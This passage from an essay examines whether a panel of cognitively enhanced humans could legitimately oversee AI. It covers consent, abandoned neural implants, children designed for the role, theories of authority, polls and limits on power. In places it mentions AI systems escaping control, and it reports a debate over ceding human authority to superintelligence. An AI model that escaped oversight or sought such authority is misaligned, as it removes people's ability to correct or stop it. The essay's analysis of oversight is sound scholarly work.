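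Secrecy makes valid consent harder to obtain. Before the Gulf War of 1990–91, the British government vaccinated its troops against anthrax, plague and whooping cough. It classified the programme so that Iraq would not learn what the troops were protected against, and many soldiers never understood which vaccines they had received. A government might likewise hide how its overseers' implants worked, to keep AI companies or hostile states from exploiting their weaknesses. The volunteers would then know too little to give valid consent.

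Latheef and Henschke think that a soldier may sometimes have a duty to accept enhancement. They compare the decision to a choice between a familiar weapon and a less comfortable one that is equally effective against the enemy but kills fewer civilians. They argue that the soldier ought to use the second weapon, and likewise ought to accept an intervention that reliably leads to better moral decisions. People also know when they enlist that they will have to follow orders.

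This argument gives the panel's recruiters only limited support. It applies to people whose job already forces them to make life-and-death decisions, and the engineer can avoid those decisions by turning down the job. Latheef and Henschke also require good evidence that the intervention works and has no serious side effects, which nobody has for large enhancements. They limit their conclusion to methods that are neither invasive nor permanent, which excludes an implant that nobody can remove, partly because military service usually ends while an enhancement may not.

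Still, an appeal to duty is not always improper pressure. A man who gives his sister a kidney out of duty has consented, perhaps more thoughtfully than someone who does it for praise. The appeal becomes objectionable when the person making it exaggerates the benefit or makes it hard to refuse. An honest recruiter would tell the engineer that the methods tested so far on healthy adults have small effects, and that the panel might do no better with her than without her. The government could keep secret the names of people who refuse, and pay for a doctor who doesn't answer to the recruiters. Military doctors often lack this independence because they owe loyalty to both their patients and their commanders.

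Some employers use what Chatham House calls occupational consent, under which people may refuse an intervention but cannot then do the job. Surgeons need a hepatitis B vaccination, and people who spend the winter at Australia's Antarctic stations must have their appendix removed first. A panel overseeing AI could adopt the same rule, since nobody is entitled to a seat on it. But Chatham House doubts that performance-enhancing drugs for soldiers would qualify under British law, which allows such conditions for health and safety reasons. The rule would also be harsher on people already in the job, since an AI inspector with a mortgage who was told to accept an implant or leave would be under much more pressure than an applicant.

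### The right to leave

Patients in medical trials can usually withdraw by stopping a drug. *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, explains why withdrawing is harder with an implant. Brain tissue grows around it and adapts to it, so removing it can cause lasting damage. Neuralink's leaders have said that its electrodes may be removable for about three months, after which the threads become embedded. Leaving the device in place is not always a good option either, because its maker may stop supporting it, as these cases collected by Kouvas and colleagues show.

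| Company | Purpose of the implant | People affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Restoring hand movement | More than 250 | Closed in 2001, ending technical support |
| NeuroVista | Predicting epileptic seizures | 15 | Went bankrupt in 2013; patients were advised to have it removed |
| Autonomic Technologies | Treating cluster headaches | More than 700 | Collapsed in 2019, cutting off the software that adjusted the device |
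| Second Sight | Restoring some sight | About 350 | Laid off most of its staff in 2020, leaving the device obsolete |

The devices had not necessarily failed. NeuroVista's device met its targets in 11 of 15 patients. Rita Leggett, who had a brain implant removed, said it was like losing a part of herself. Ross Doerr received Second Sight's implant after the company promised lifetime support. He told Science Friday that "lifetime" turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise".

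These patients were ill, and their implants restored something they had lost. The engineer would be healthy, so losing support for her device could leave her worse off than if she had never volunteered. Saver and Saver find that abandoned patients are unlikely to win in court under present law. The government that recruited her should therefore promise lifelong care before the operation and set aside the money where a later government cannot spend it. Kouvas and colleagues suggest similar funds for patients, along with standard parts and stored copies of the designs so that other firms could do repairs.

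The public has its own reasons to care whether she can leave. Suppose the panel approves a system she believes is dangerous, and members who resign lose access to the computers their implants rely on. She would have to choose between following her conscience and keeping a large part of her mind, and many people would stay and sign off on the system. An overseer with too much to lose by resigning also cannot credibly threaten to resign, so the public would lose one of the few warnings it could understand. She should be able to give up her seat without giving up her enhancement, and neither the panel nor the maker of her device should be able to use the enhancement against her.

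A government might be reluctant to let an enhanced overseer quit, since an AI company would pay a great deal for her abilities. It could reasonably bar her from working for companies she had recently regulated, as governments do with some former officials. But it could not force her to keep serving, because a job she can never leave is servitude, even if she accepted it freely.

### Children cannot agree in advance

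Large gains might depend on genetic methods, most of which parents would use before a child existed or while it was an embryo. Editing and selection raise different questions about consent. Editing changes the genes of an embryo that could have grown up without the change, whereas selection determines which embryo becomes a child. If parents chose a girl's embryo from ten, it is hard to say that the choice wronged her, because she would not exist if they had chosen differently. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. She can still complain about how her parents treat her afterwards.

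In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement. Parents choose a trait with intentions that later become expectations. A child can argue with her parents about piano lessons and eventually refuse to go, but she cannot argue with a decision they made before she was born. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (Pugh, 2015) explains that what she wants to rebel against is in her own body.

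Habermas also argues that people can see their lives as their own only because nobody designed their genes. A person whom someone else designed might be unable to regard herself as an equal member of the moral community, since she and her designer can never change places. He makes an exception for preventing terrible diseases, because parents can safely assume the child would have agreed.

With the panel, the inequality would run in both directions, because the designed children would grow up to hold power over the generation that designed them. Neither side would have agreed to the other's power, and each might have reason to resent the other.

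A common reply is that nobody consents to their genes. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* argues that if unchosen genetic influences were incompatible with equality or autonomy, neither equality nor autonomy would ever have existed. Habermas can answer that getting genes by chance is different from having another person choose them. This distinction is fair, but it matters less than it seems to once the child is born, because her parents can't go on changing her genes. Their continuing power over her comes from how they bring her up, as it does for every other child. Pugh adds that Habermas's exception for disease fits badly with the rest of his theory, since parents who remove a disease gene are also replacing chance with their own choice.

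Another objection draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argues that children have a right to an open future, which adults must protect until the children can use it. Parents who keep a daughter out of school violate this right, because many careers will be closed to her by the time she is old enough to choose one. Dena Davis extends the right to genetics and argues that parents should not, for example, select for deafness. The right seems to favour greater intelligence, which is useful in almost any life, but Davis warns that parents may choose even a useful trait "with very particular life plans in mind".

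*Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) replies to both Habermas and Davis that cognitive enhancement would usually make a child more autonomous. Most theories of autonomy imply that people govern their lives better if they can reason well, understand their options and examine their own motives. Solomon Asch showed that people would give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines if everyone around them did, and later studies found that more intelligent people were better at resisting this pressure. An enhanced child might also find it easier to notice and reject her parents' plans for her. Habermas doesn't object to parents sending children to school without their consent, because education helps children to think for themselves.

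This is a strong reply to the claim that enhancement in itself makes a child less free. The evidence on manipulation is thinner. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on whether intelligence protects people from deception, and they accept that very controlling parents could still succeed in manipulating a child. They also deny that more autonomous people may decide for less autonomous ones, who they say should get help to decide for themselves.

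### A child made for a task

Schaefer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that parents who wanted a more autonomous child would have a specific life in mind for her. The organisers of a programme to produce overseers would have one in mind, because they would choose a trait that opens many careers in order to steer the child into one of them. According to Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas would also condemn parents who train a small child so intensively at tennis that she is fit for little else. An enhanced child would be fit for many things, but she might feel just as trapped.

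The expectations would also come from far more people than her parents. If governments had halted AI development until her generation grew up, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, billions of people would have spent 20 years waiting for her to start work. Patients would have died waiting for medicines that the halt delayed. She could understand this better than most children, which might make it harder for her to say no.

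A person who never asked to be enhanced must still be free to refuse the role. She may have some duty to help, as a doctor on an aeroplane has a duty to help a passenger who collapses, but that duty comes from her ability, not from a debt to the people who enhanced her. She owes no more than someone born with the same ability. Nobody should make her repay the cost of her enhancement or treat her as a failure if she chooses another career.

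A programme that took consent seriously would have to expect refusals. If one in five enhanced adults wanted to be an overseer and was suited to it, filling 50 seats would require enhancing 250 children, and the other 200 would be free to do anything else, including building AI. If nobody wanted the job, the seats would stay empty. An organiser who could not accept that outcome would be under great pressure to raise the children in isolation, or to teach them from infancy that the world depended on them.

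It would be better to separate creating enhanced children from recruiting overseers. If amplification were widely available, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, parents could use it for the same reasons they choose good schools. Recruiters would approach only adults, who could consider the job as anyone else would. Some parents would still have plans for their children, but no institution would have created a child to use as an overseer.

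### Wronged overseers and rightful power

Whether the 50 members validly consented to enhancement does not settle whether they have authority over other people. Even if the organisers did everything wrong, and the members grew up in a closed school that prepared them for nothing else, the members' decisions could still have authority. If a judge's father bullied her into studying law, he wronged her, but the people she sentences cannot appeal on that ground. Fifty volunteers who understood every risk and agreed freely would have consented to the changes to their own brains, but they could not give themselves permission to govern anyone else.

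The two questions are connected, though, when the wrong continues. For centuries, Ottoman officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. Some rose very high, including Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who was taken from Bosnia and was grand vizier from 1565 to 1579. This cruelty was useful to the sultans because men cut off from their families had nobody else to depend on. Overseers raised to obey might be just as useful to their makers. The public would believe that 50 independent people were checking AI systems, while whoever had run the school held the real power.

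If the panel's members were now free to refuse the work, resign and criticise the people who made them, the wrong would be in the past. They would deserve an apology and compensation, and the public could accept their work without approving of how they gained their abilities, much as doctors use knowledge that earlier doctors gained unethically. But the public could not use that excuse if it let the school prepare the next 50 children, because the panel claimed to act for everyone, including those children.

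## How could everyone else authorise such overseers?

To act for everyone, the panel would need authority over people in nearly 200 countries. An AI system that the panel approved could escape and kill people in all of them. If the panel blocked a cure, patients everywhere would go without it. But the world has no electorate to appoint the panel or parliament to dismiss it. Philosophers have described several other ways power can become legitimate. Most of them had states in mind, so applying their ideas to AI oversight goes beyond what they argued.

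### Asking everyone

The simplest answer is consent. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, so nobody can have political power over them unless they agree to it. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to be governed, but Locke held that people consent tacitly by living in a country and using its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Tacit consent is even weaker as a justification for the panel, because people who dislike its decisions cannot move anywhere outside its authority.

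A panel that relied on actual consent would need everyone to agree. If 99.9% of the world's eight billion people agreed, the other eight million would still be free to ignore the panel, and the companies most eager to train dangerous systems would probably be among them. Consent could support a voluntary scheme in which companies asked the panel to review their work, but not a ban that binds those who refuse.

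An election doesn't require everyone's consent, because the majority may bind the minority if everyone has an equal vote. But it is hard to decide who gets to vote, since an electorate cannot vote on its own boundaries before it exists. Many theorists answer that everyone affected by a decision should have a say, which for the panel means the whole world. Each of the 50 members would then represent 160 million people, and someone would have to run polling stations in countries whose governments do not allow free elections. Voters in different countries can elect a shared body, as voters in the 27 countries of the European Union elect the European Parliament, but those countries first signed treaties agreeing to be bound.

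Someone would also have to decide who could stand in a world election. In Iran, an appointed Guardian Council decides which candidates may run for president, and voters choose among those it approves. If the organisers of the enhancement programme drew up the list of candidates for the panel, voters worldwide could likewise have little choice.

### Appointment by governments

A treaty is a more realistic way to authorise such overseers, because states can bind themselves by agreement and each government acts for its own citizens. The International Criminal Court works this way, with member states electing its 18 judges for nine-year terms.

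A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the International Criminal Court. If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty on AI, the panel would not oversee the countries that train the most capable systems. If only those two joined, the panel might be effective, but it would decide what risks Nigerians and Brazilians should run without asking them. Governments also do not always represent their people, and a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what the dictator's subjects would accept. Treaty bodies often give each state one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

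A treaty would give the panel much authority only if every country able to train the most capable systems joined, other countries had a real part in choosing the members, and national legislatures debated the terms in public. The panel would have only the powers listed in the treaty. People living under dictators would still have no voice, as with every existing treaty.

### What people would agree to

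Some philosophers ask what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions, whether or not they have accepted it. In Rawls's version, people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who could turn out to be a patient, a healthy neighbour, an AI engineer or one of the enhanced would probably want somebody to have the power to stop a system that could kill everyone. She would also want assurance that the panel did not value enhanced lives more than others, since she would most likely be unenhanced. Estlund's related test requires that nobody have a qualified objection to a form of government.

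The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A man's willingness to lend his neighbour his car doesn't entitle her to take it without asking. Defenders of hypothetical consent can reply that it is a test of whether power is justifiable, not a replacement for actual consent. Even so, the test could show only that some panel would be acceptable, not why these 50 people should sit on it when thousands of others might do just as well.

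Hypothetical consent would also be a dangerous argument for the panel to use. Its members could claim to know better than ordinary people what ordinary people would agree to if they thought clearly, and ordinary people would find that hard to dispute. So people outside the panel would have to make that judgment.

### Trustees for humanity

Suppose a six-year-old inherits a house and a trustee manages it for him. He did not choose the trustee and cannot judge her work, but she still has the authority to find tenants and pay for repairs. Lawyers call someone with this kind of power over another person's interests a fiduciary. Parents and company directors are also fiduciaries.

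The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent argues that the state is a fiduciary too. As Rost summarises the theory, a state's authority comes from what it owes its people, not from their consent or its superior knowledge. People need not choose their fiduciary, but the fiduciary must act in their interest, and the arrangement must remain revocable. Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle have extended the theory to international law. Rost considers it the theory that best accommodates an AI with a limited public office, because it does not require an election. It would suit a panel of enhanced humans for the same reason.

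The duty of loyalty makes a trustee's power legitimate, as consent does for power in other theories. The public doesn't choose a trustee as it chooses an elected official, so her power is rightful only while she uses it for the purpose she holds it for. If she lets the house cheaply to her brother, she is using a power nobody gave her. The law therefore usually expects a trustee with a conflict of interest to step aside, even if she believes she can be fair. In the brain disease case, every member of the panel would have a personal interest in the cure, because only enhanced people can get the disease. All 50 would therefore have to leave the decision to unenhanced people.

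Beneficiaries must be able to revoke a trustee's authority because otherwise they have only her word that she is loyal. A court can remove a child's trustee if she cheats him. Adults have a stronger right under English law. Since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), those who are together entitled to everything in a trust can end it whenever they all agree, whatever its founder wanted. Unenhanced people are mostly in the position of those adults, not of a child. A panel that claimed to be their trustee would therefore have to let them end the arrangement without proving wrongdoing, though requiring all eight billion to agree would make that right worthless.

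Critics of trusteeship point out that rulers have used it as an excuse to govern people who could have governed themselves. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the victors' control because their peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves". South Africa received what is now Namibia and imposed apartheid there. The United Nations General Assembly ended this mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1971, but South Africa kept control until 1990. Revoking a trustee's power has little effect unless someone else can enforce the decision. The officials who carry out the panel's decisions would therefore have to stop as soon as governments withdrew its mandate.

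### Representing people who think differently

In the 1760s, British politicians told American colonists that Parliament represented them even though they could not vote for it. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, recalls the colonists' revolt when discussing how enhanced and unenhanced people might treat each other. Voters might decide that people with extreme enhancements were no longer human, or enhancement might become so common that the unenhanced counted as disabled and lost the vote. After the American Civil War, some states made voters pass literacy tests but exempted the descendants of men who could vote before 1867, which kept many black citizens from voting.

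Blodgett-Ford proposes that everyone, enhanced or not, should have a direct vote, and argues that voting rights granted "by fiat" to people who had no part in designing the system are not legitimate. On this view, the panel's founders could not design the whole scheme themselves and then offer everyone else a vote in it. This standard is demanding, since almost every existing constitution was created without the participation of many people it governed. Blodgett-Ford responds by treating any system as provisional, so that the people it left out can help rebuild it.

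Whether enhanced people could represent others also depends on how well they understand them. Edmund Burke, writing in 1792 about Irish Catholics, accepted that politicians could represent people who had not voted for them, provided they shared those people's interests and feelings. He added that this would not last unless some of the excluded people could elect their own representatives. The panel's members would share the public's interest in not dying, but they might not share a person's fear of being cheated by a machine she does not understand.

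Parents speak for babies, and guardians speak for people with dementia, even though their minds are very different. But they mostly look after needs that are easy to guess, such as safety and comfort. It is much harder to guess how much risk another adult would accept for a new medicine. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that shared experience matters most when a group distrusts its representatives or has not yet worked out what it wants, because representatives must then rely on their own sense of what the group would say. In overseeing AI, both the distrust and the uncertainty are likely.

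A panel member enhanced at 40 would at least remember thinking as other people do, while someone enhanced as an embryo would not. But memory is an imperfect guide. Many adults are poor at imagining what a six-year-old wants, even though they were once six themselves.

### No time to ask

Some people would say that the danger of extinction justifies overseeing AI without everyone's authorisation. A passer-by who sees a child stepping in front of a bus pulls him back without asking anyone's permission. If AI might kill everyone, the delay from negotiating a treaty first could be fatal.

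This argument has some merit. Someone can take the keys from a drunk driver without being elected, because the driver had no right to endanger other people. Rost cites researchers who hold that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is itself an impermissible imposition. If they are right, building superintelligence requires permission more than trying to stop it does.

However, the argument supports stopping AI systems but not approving them. When the panel lets a company train a system with a 2% risk of escape, it exposes everyone to that risk, and its position is closer to the driver's. The argument also doesn't justify a special role for enhanced humans, since an ordinary government can close a data centre.

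Overseers enhanced as embryos would take 20 years to grow up, so an emergency too urgent for public consultation would also be too urgent for producing the panel. If there is time to wait 20 years for the panel, people can use those years to negotiate about it. Only a fast and powerful method for enhancing adults would avoid this problem.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that they come to seem normal and then expand. Unlike a flood, an AI emergency might have no clear end, since the panel could say it continued for as long as anyone was able to build dangerous AI. The panel would therefore need narrow powers and an end date, though even an end date might not be enough. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years, but by 1937 he controlled the parliament that renewed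 it. South Africa's present constitution sets stricter limits, under which a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. Similarly, an emergency panel might be able to halt an AI system for only 90 days unless governments voted to continue the halt.

### What people say in surveys

None of the surveys described here asked about enhanced people overseeing AI, so the evidence comes from related questions, mostly put to Americans. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* surveyed 10,260 adults from 1 to 7 November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. The "widespread use" of brain chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately was a bad idea for society according to 56% and a good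 one according to 13%, and 78% would not want such a chip themselves. Only 24% thought the chips would improve people's decisions, while 31% expected worse decisions and 42% no real difference. This is the most relevant result, because a panel with brain implants would base its claim to power on better judgement. But only 5% had heard a lot about the idea, and respondents might feel differently about 50 overseers than about chips in general use.

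People are more open to using embryo tests, though the wording matters. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,467 people in the United States and 623 in China. The University of Oxford's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, gives the results. When about half of the American sample were asked whether they would test embryos for various traits, 65% said they would test for low IQ and 79% for heart disease. The rest chose between pairs of embryos. They were 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo with a raised chance of low IQ, and 40 points less likely to pick one with a raised chance of heart disease. The pattern in China was similar.

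Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier studies asked about selecting for high IQ and found less support. A programme to produce overseers would aim for the very top of the range, which may be less popular still. Support for gene editing, which the largest gains might require, was lower in an earlier American survey. Laboratory Equipment's *U.S. Citizens Interested in Genetic Technologies to Enhance Child Intelligence* reports that 28% would use gene editing to improve a child's chances of getting into a top-100 college.

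Three American surveys on who should control AI used different lists of options and got different answers. The surveys appear in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND; *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025); and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), which describes a Fox News poll.

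| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Most popular answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 adults, March and April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above", followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop" advanced AI? | International scientific organisations, followed by national regulators |
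| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, 12 to 15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | The tech industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) |

Technology companies came first in the Fox News poll but only fourth in Bryson Gillette's survey, which offered several scientific bodies as answers. The reported answers in the Fox News poll include none. The Fox News result probably does not reflect deep trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

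Sargent and colleagues count people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have rejected every option on the list. The researchers also found that people who thought monitoring AI was more important were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership, which is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a treaty. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms.

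More recent polls show strong support for human control of AI, but they don't show which humans people want in control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters polled the same month opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollsters defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a third September poll, of 1,502 registered voters, in which members of both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. An AI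 safety campaigner's organisation commissioned that poll, and few people would choose billionaires over the public. AI also came last among 13 issues these voters cared about.

If future surveys found large majorities in favour of the panel in every country, that would show that governments could probably enforce its decisions without much resistance, and that fewer people objected to it than critics feared. But a survey would not appoint anyone, because respondents are giving an opinion rather than making a decision, and they cannot set conditions or hold the panel to what they said. The hostility to brain chips shows that the panel's founders would have to persuade most people that enhancement improves judgement. It does not prove that an enhanced panel would be illegitimate, since people may change their minds as they learn more.

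### Who may hand over power?

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed the statement. That is about one person in 60,000, so the signatories cannot speak for humanity any more than the panel could.

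The Statement's two conditions are still useful for thinking about the panel. Enhanced scientists might help to produce a scientific consensus, although agreement among 50 of them would hardly be broad. They could not supply the public's agreement, however clever they were. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a majority of the world's people, a majority in each country, or something else. The American public does not seem to have agreed yet. In the Bryson Gillette survey, which the Future of Life Institute published, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

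In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about giving power to AI itself. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people have good reason to drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping people in charge.

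Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

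The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks. A passenger chooses to get in and can get out again, and a government with authority over the roads has allowed the car to drive, but nobody can opt out of a decision about the whole world. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is helpful, but some jobs involve both. For example, estimating that a new AI system has a 2% chance of escaping is a task, but deciding that the system may go ahead is governing, whether an AI or a panel of enhanced people decides.

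None of the people in this dispute had the authority to hand over power on humanity's behalf. Two weeks earlier, Teslo had written about visions of rule by AI and found it hard to see how they would involve the consent of most of humanity. Musk has backed brain technology as a way for humans to keep an advantage over AI, but enhancement does not avoid the problem of consent, because if only a few people had that advantage, putting them in charge would also hand over power.

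Locke thought that the people only delegate power to a legislature, so even elected members "cannot pass it over to others". Governments could therefore lend the panel some of their power if they could take it back, but they could not make the panel permanent. Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not do so, because people born later would live under the panel without having had a say.

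## Which arrangements would make the overseers' power easier to justify?

If governments can only lend power to a panel of enhanced people, they have to settle the terms. They could widen access to enhancement, limit what the panel may do, or change how people get onto it. They could also do without enhanced people and give ordinary overseers better tools. Each option would weaken some objections to the panel, but most would reduce safety, cost money or delay medicines.

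### Enhancement for everyone

A panel of 50 is alarming partly because nobody outside it could do its work. If anyone could get the same enhancement, outsiders could check the panel's reasoning and apply for its seats.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that access to intelligence enhancement will be open, although this makes the case harder to argue because there can be no promise that only good people would become more intelligent. But restricting the technology to a chosen few would give everyone else a fair grievance, and the conflict would make the restriction hard to maintain. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, and Benson-Tilsen thinks this gives society a strong claim to equal access to any better genetic method, at least once the expensive early stage is over.

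Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, argues that wide access to biomedical interventions intended to improve people's ability to acquire knowledge would also protect democracy from rule by experts. He writes mainly about courts, and he accepts that governments owe citizens reasons they can understand. Suppose a government bans private schools and makes parents use the nearest public one. Its reasons may be in long reports and costings that few parents can follow. Some parents will resist the policy whatever its merits, and others will defer to the experts because they would rather not second-guess them. If enough people defer, the experts rule in practice. Citizens who could absorb and remember more of the reports would be better able to judge the government's reasons.

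Danaher also warns that enhancing judges without enhancing jurors, lawyers and litigants might worsen the threat of epistocracy. He does not discuss AI oversight, but the warning applies even more clearly to a panel that is enhanced while the public is not.

In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what people need to be good citizens. They cite an estimate that completing an American tax return takes an IQ of about 90, which would put it beyond more than a fifth of adults. Voters face much harder questions about climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. They think enhancing only political leaders would not be enough, because the public would still have to notice if a leader became corrupt, which is also demanding.

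They consider the objection that general enhancement would defeat itself, since cleverer scientists would create new problems as fast as cleverer voters learned to understand the old ones. They reply that if scientists use enhancement, voters have even more reason to do so. They are right, but this doesn't show that voters would keep up. Benson-Tilsen suspects that enhancement would speed up AI research more than it would speed up regulation. If so, open access could leave the public further behind.

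Open access would not mean equal use, either. Most Americans in Pew's survey did not want a brain chip, and people in poor countries who did might wait decades for one. In *Enhancing equality*, Giubilini and Minerva propose giving enhancements to people from disadvantaged backgrounds and prohibiting privileged people from using them. A panel recruited under that rule would not be suspected of serving the rich. But the rule would require the kind of selection that Benson-Tilsen thinks is unworkable, and wealthy parents could travel to a country without it.

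People who decline enhancement might also come under pressure to accept it. Danaher replies that coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than they already are. A company that sells a cure to a dying patient is making an offer, and he thinks enhancement is an offer too, because it gives people a way to avoid being ruled by experts. This is convincing for the first people who choose, but once most people have accepted, employers and banks may have adapted to enhanced staff and customers. Anyone who still declines would then be worse off than before because of what others chose. Open access therefore needs a second policy that keeps ordinary life manageable for people who decline.

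### Enhancements that go out of date

Free access to enhancements would not keep people equal if the enhancements quickly became obsolete, a problem Sparrow (2015) raises in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*. He imagines enhancements improving about as fast as consumer electronics, so that they look clunky after five years and embarrassingly old after ten. People could switch to a better drug, but they could not replace the genes they were conceived with, and scar tissue might prevent surgeons from replacing an implant. Sparrow thinks the time people spend at the height of their powers relative to others could shrink from 20 or 30 years to two or three years in their early twenties. To keep everyone equal, the state would have to enhance the whole population again every few years.

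He concludes that it might be rational to want a ban on enhancements that cannot be updated, even though each person would have reason to use them while they were available. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030 but worse ones than those conceived in 2040. If progress were fast enough, children's genes would be out of date by the time they were born.

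Savulescu's reply, *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, calls this levelling down. He says he would be furious if his parents could have given him 160 years of life but gave him only 80 because people born later might live to 320. He adds that people cannot become obsolete in the way genes can be obsolete for some purpose, because people's worth does not depend on the purposes they serve. Governments could distribute enhancements fairly and treat everyone as equals whatever their genes.

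Savulescu is right about people's worth, and his reply is a good reason not to ban enhancement. But people can become less suited to overseeing AI without being worth any less. If the panel's members were enhanced as embryos, a 50-year-old member would have enhancements designed 30 years earlier than a 20-year-old's. Always choosing the people with the newest enhancements would therefore mean choosing the least experienced candidates, although good oversight depends on judgement that people mostly gain with age.

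If enhancement improves quickly, the panel's members will soon be out of date. Slow improvement would avoid this problem, and Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, thinks enhancement is improving slowly now. He regards AI as a much nearer cause of human obsolescence than genetic enhancement, and he doubts that people could use enhancement to keep up with machines, because the methods are still basic. But if enhancement improves slowly, the members will fall behind the AI systems they are supposed to check.

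### Limits on what the panel may do

The mildest arrangement lets the panel advise and leaves every decision to an unenhanced regulator. This answers Estlund's objection that expertise does not make anyone a boss. But the experts may still decide in practice, as Danaher illustrates with scientific evidence in trials. Expert witnesses only assist the judge or jury, who make the decision, but courts often know too little science to detect an expert's bias and tend to defer.

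American courts try to deal with this through the Daubert test. Before admitting scientific evidence, the judge considers factors such as its error rate, its methods and whether other scientists have reviewed it. A regulator could examine the panel's advice in the same way without following the whole analysis, by asking how many planted faults the members had found and whether enhanced scientists elsewhere agreed. Danaher notes that judges need a lot of training to apply the test well, and so would regulators. Even well-trained regulators might ignore a correct warning and approve a disastrous system.

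Governments could instead let the panel block a system but not approve one alone, so a company would also need the regulator's permission. To see the downside, suppose that the panel mistakenly passes 10% of dangerous systems and the regulator passes 40%. Each also refuses 10% of safe systems, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must approve | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems refused |
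|---|---|---|
| The regulator only | 40% | 10% |
| The panel only | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 4% | 19% |

Requiring both approvals prevents the most disasters, but patients lose almost twice as many useful systems. If the regulator simply copied the panel, the results would be the same as with the panel alone. Giving the regulator the final decision would bring back the 40% figure, except to the extent that the panel's advice improved the regulator's judgement. The real error rates are unknown, but any government that wants unenhanced people to make the final decision has to accept some extra risk of this kind.

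One compromise would be to apply the 90-day limit suggested for emergencies to every halt the panel orders, so that each lapses unless a body of unenhanced people extends it. Patients and companies would then never depend on the panel's goodwill for long, which answers much of the objection from domination. The panel would also find it harder to get its favourite plan by rejecting all the others. But if the people deciding on an extension did not understand the danger, they could still let the halt lapse.

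Fixed terms would help with obsolescence and with the gradual drift of members' values away from the public's. If members served staggered ten-year terms and could not be reappointed, governments would replace five of the 50 each year, and members would have nothing to gain by pleasing whoever appointed them. Replacing a majority would take six years, though, so governments would still need a way to dismiss a bad panel sooner. Fixed terms would also remove members who had just become good at the work.

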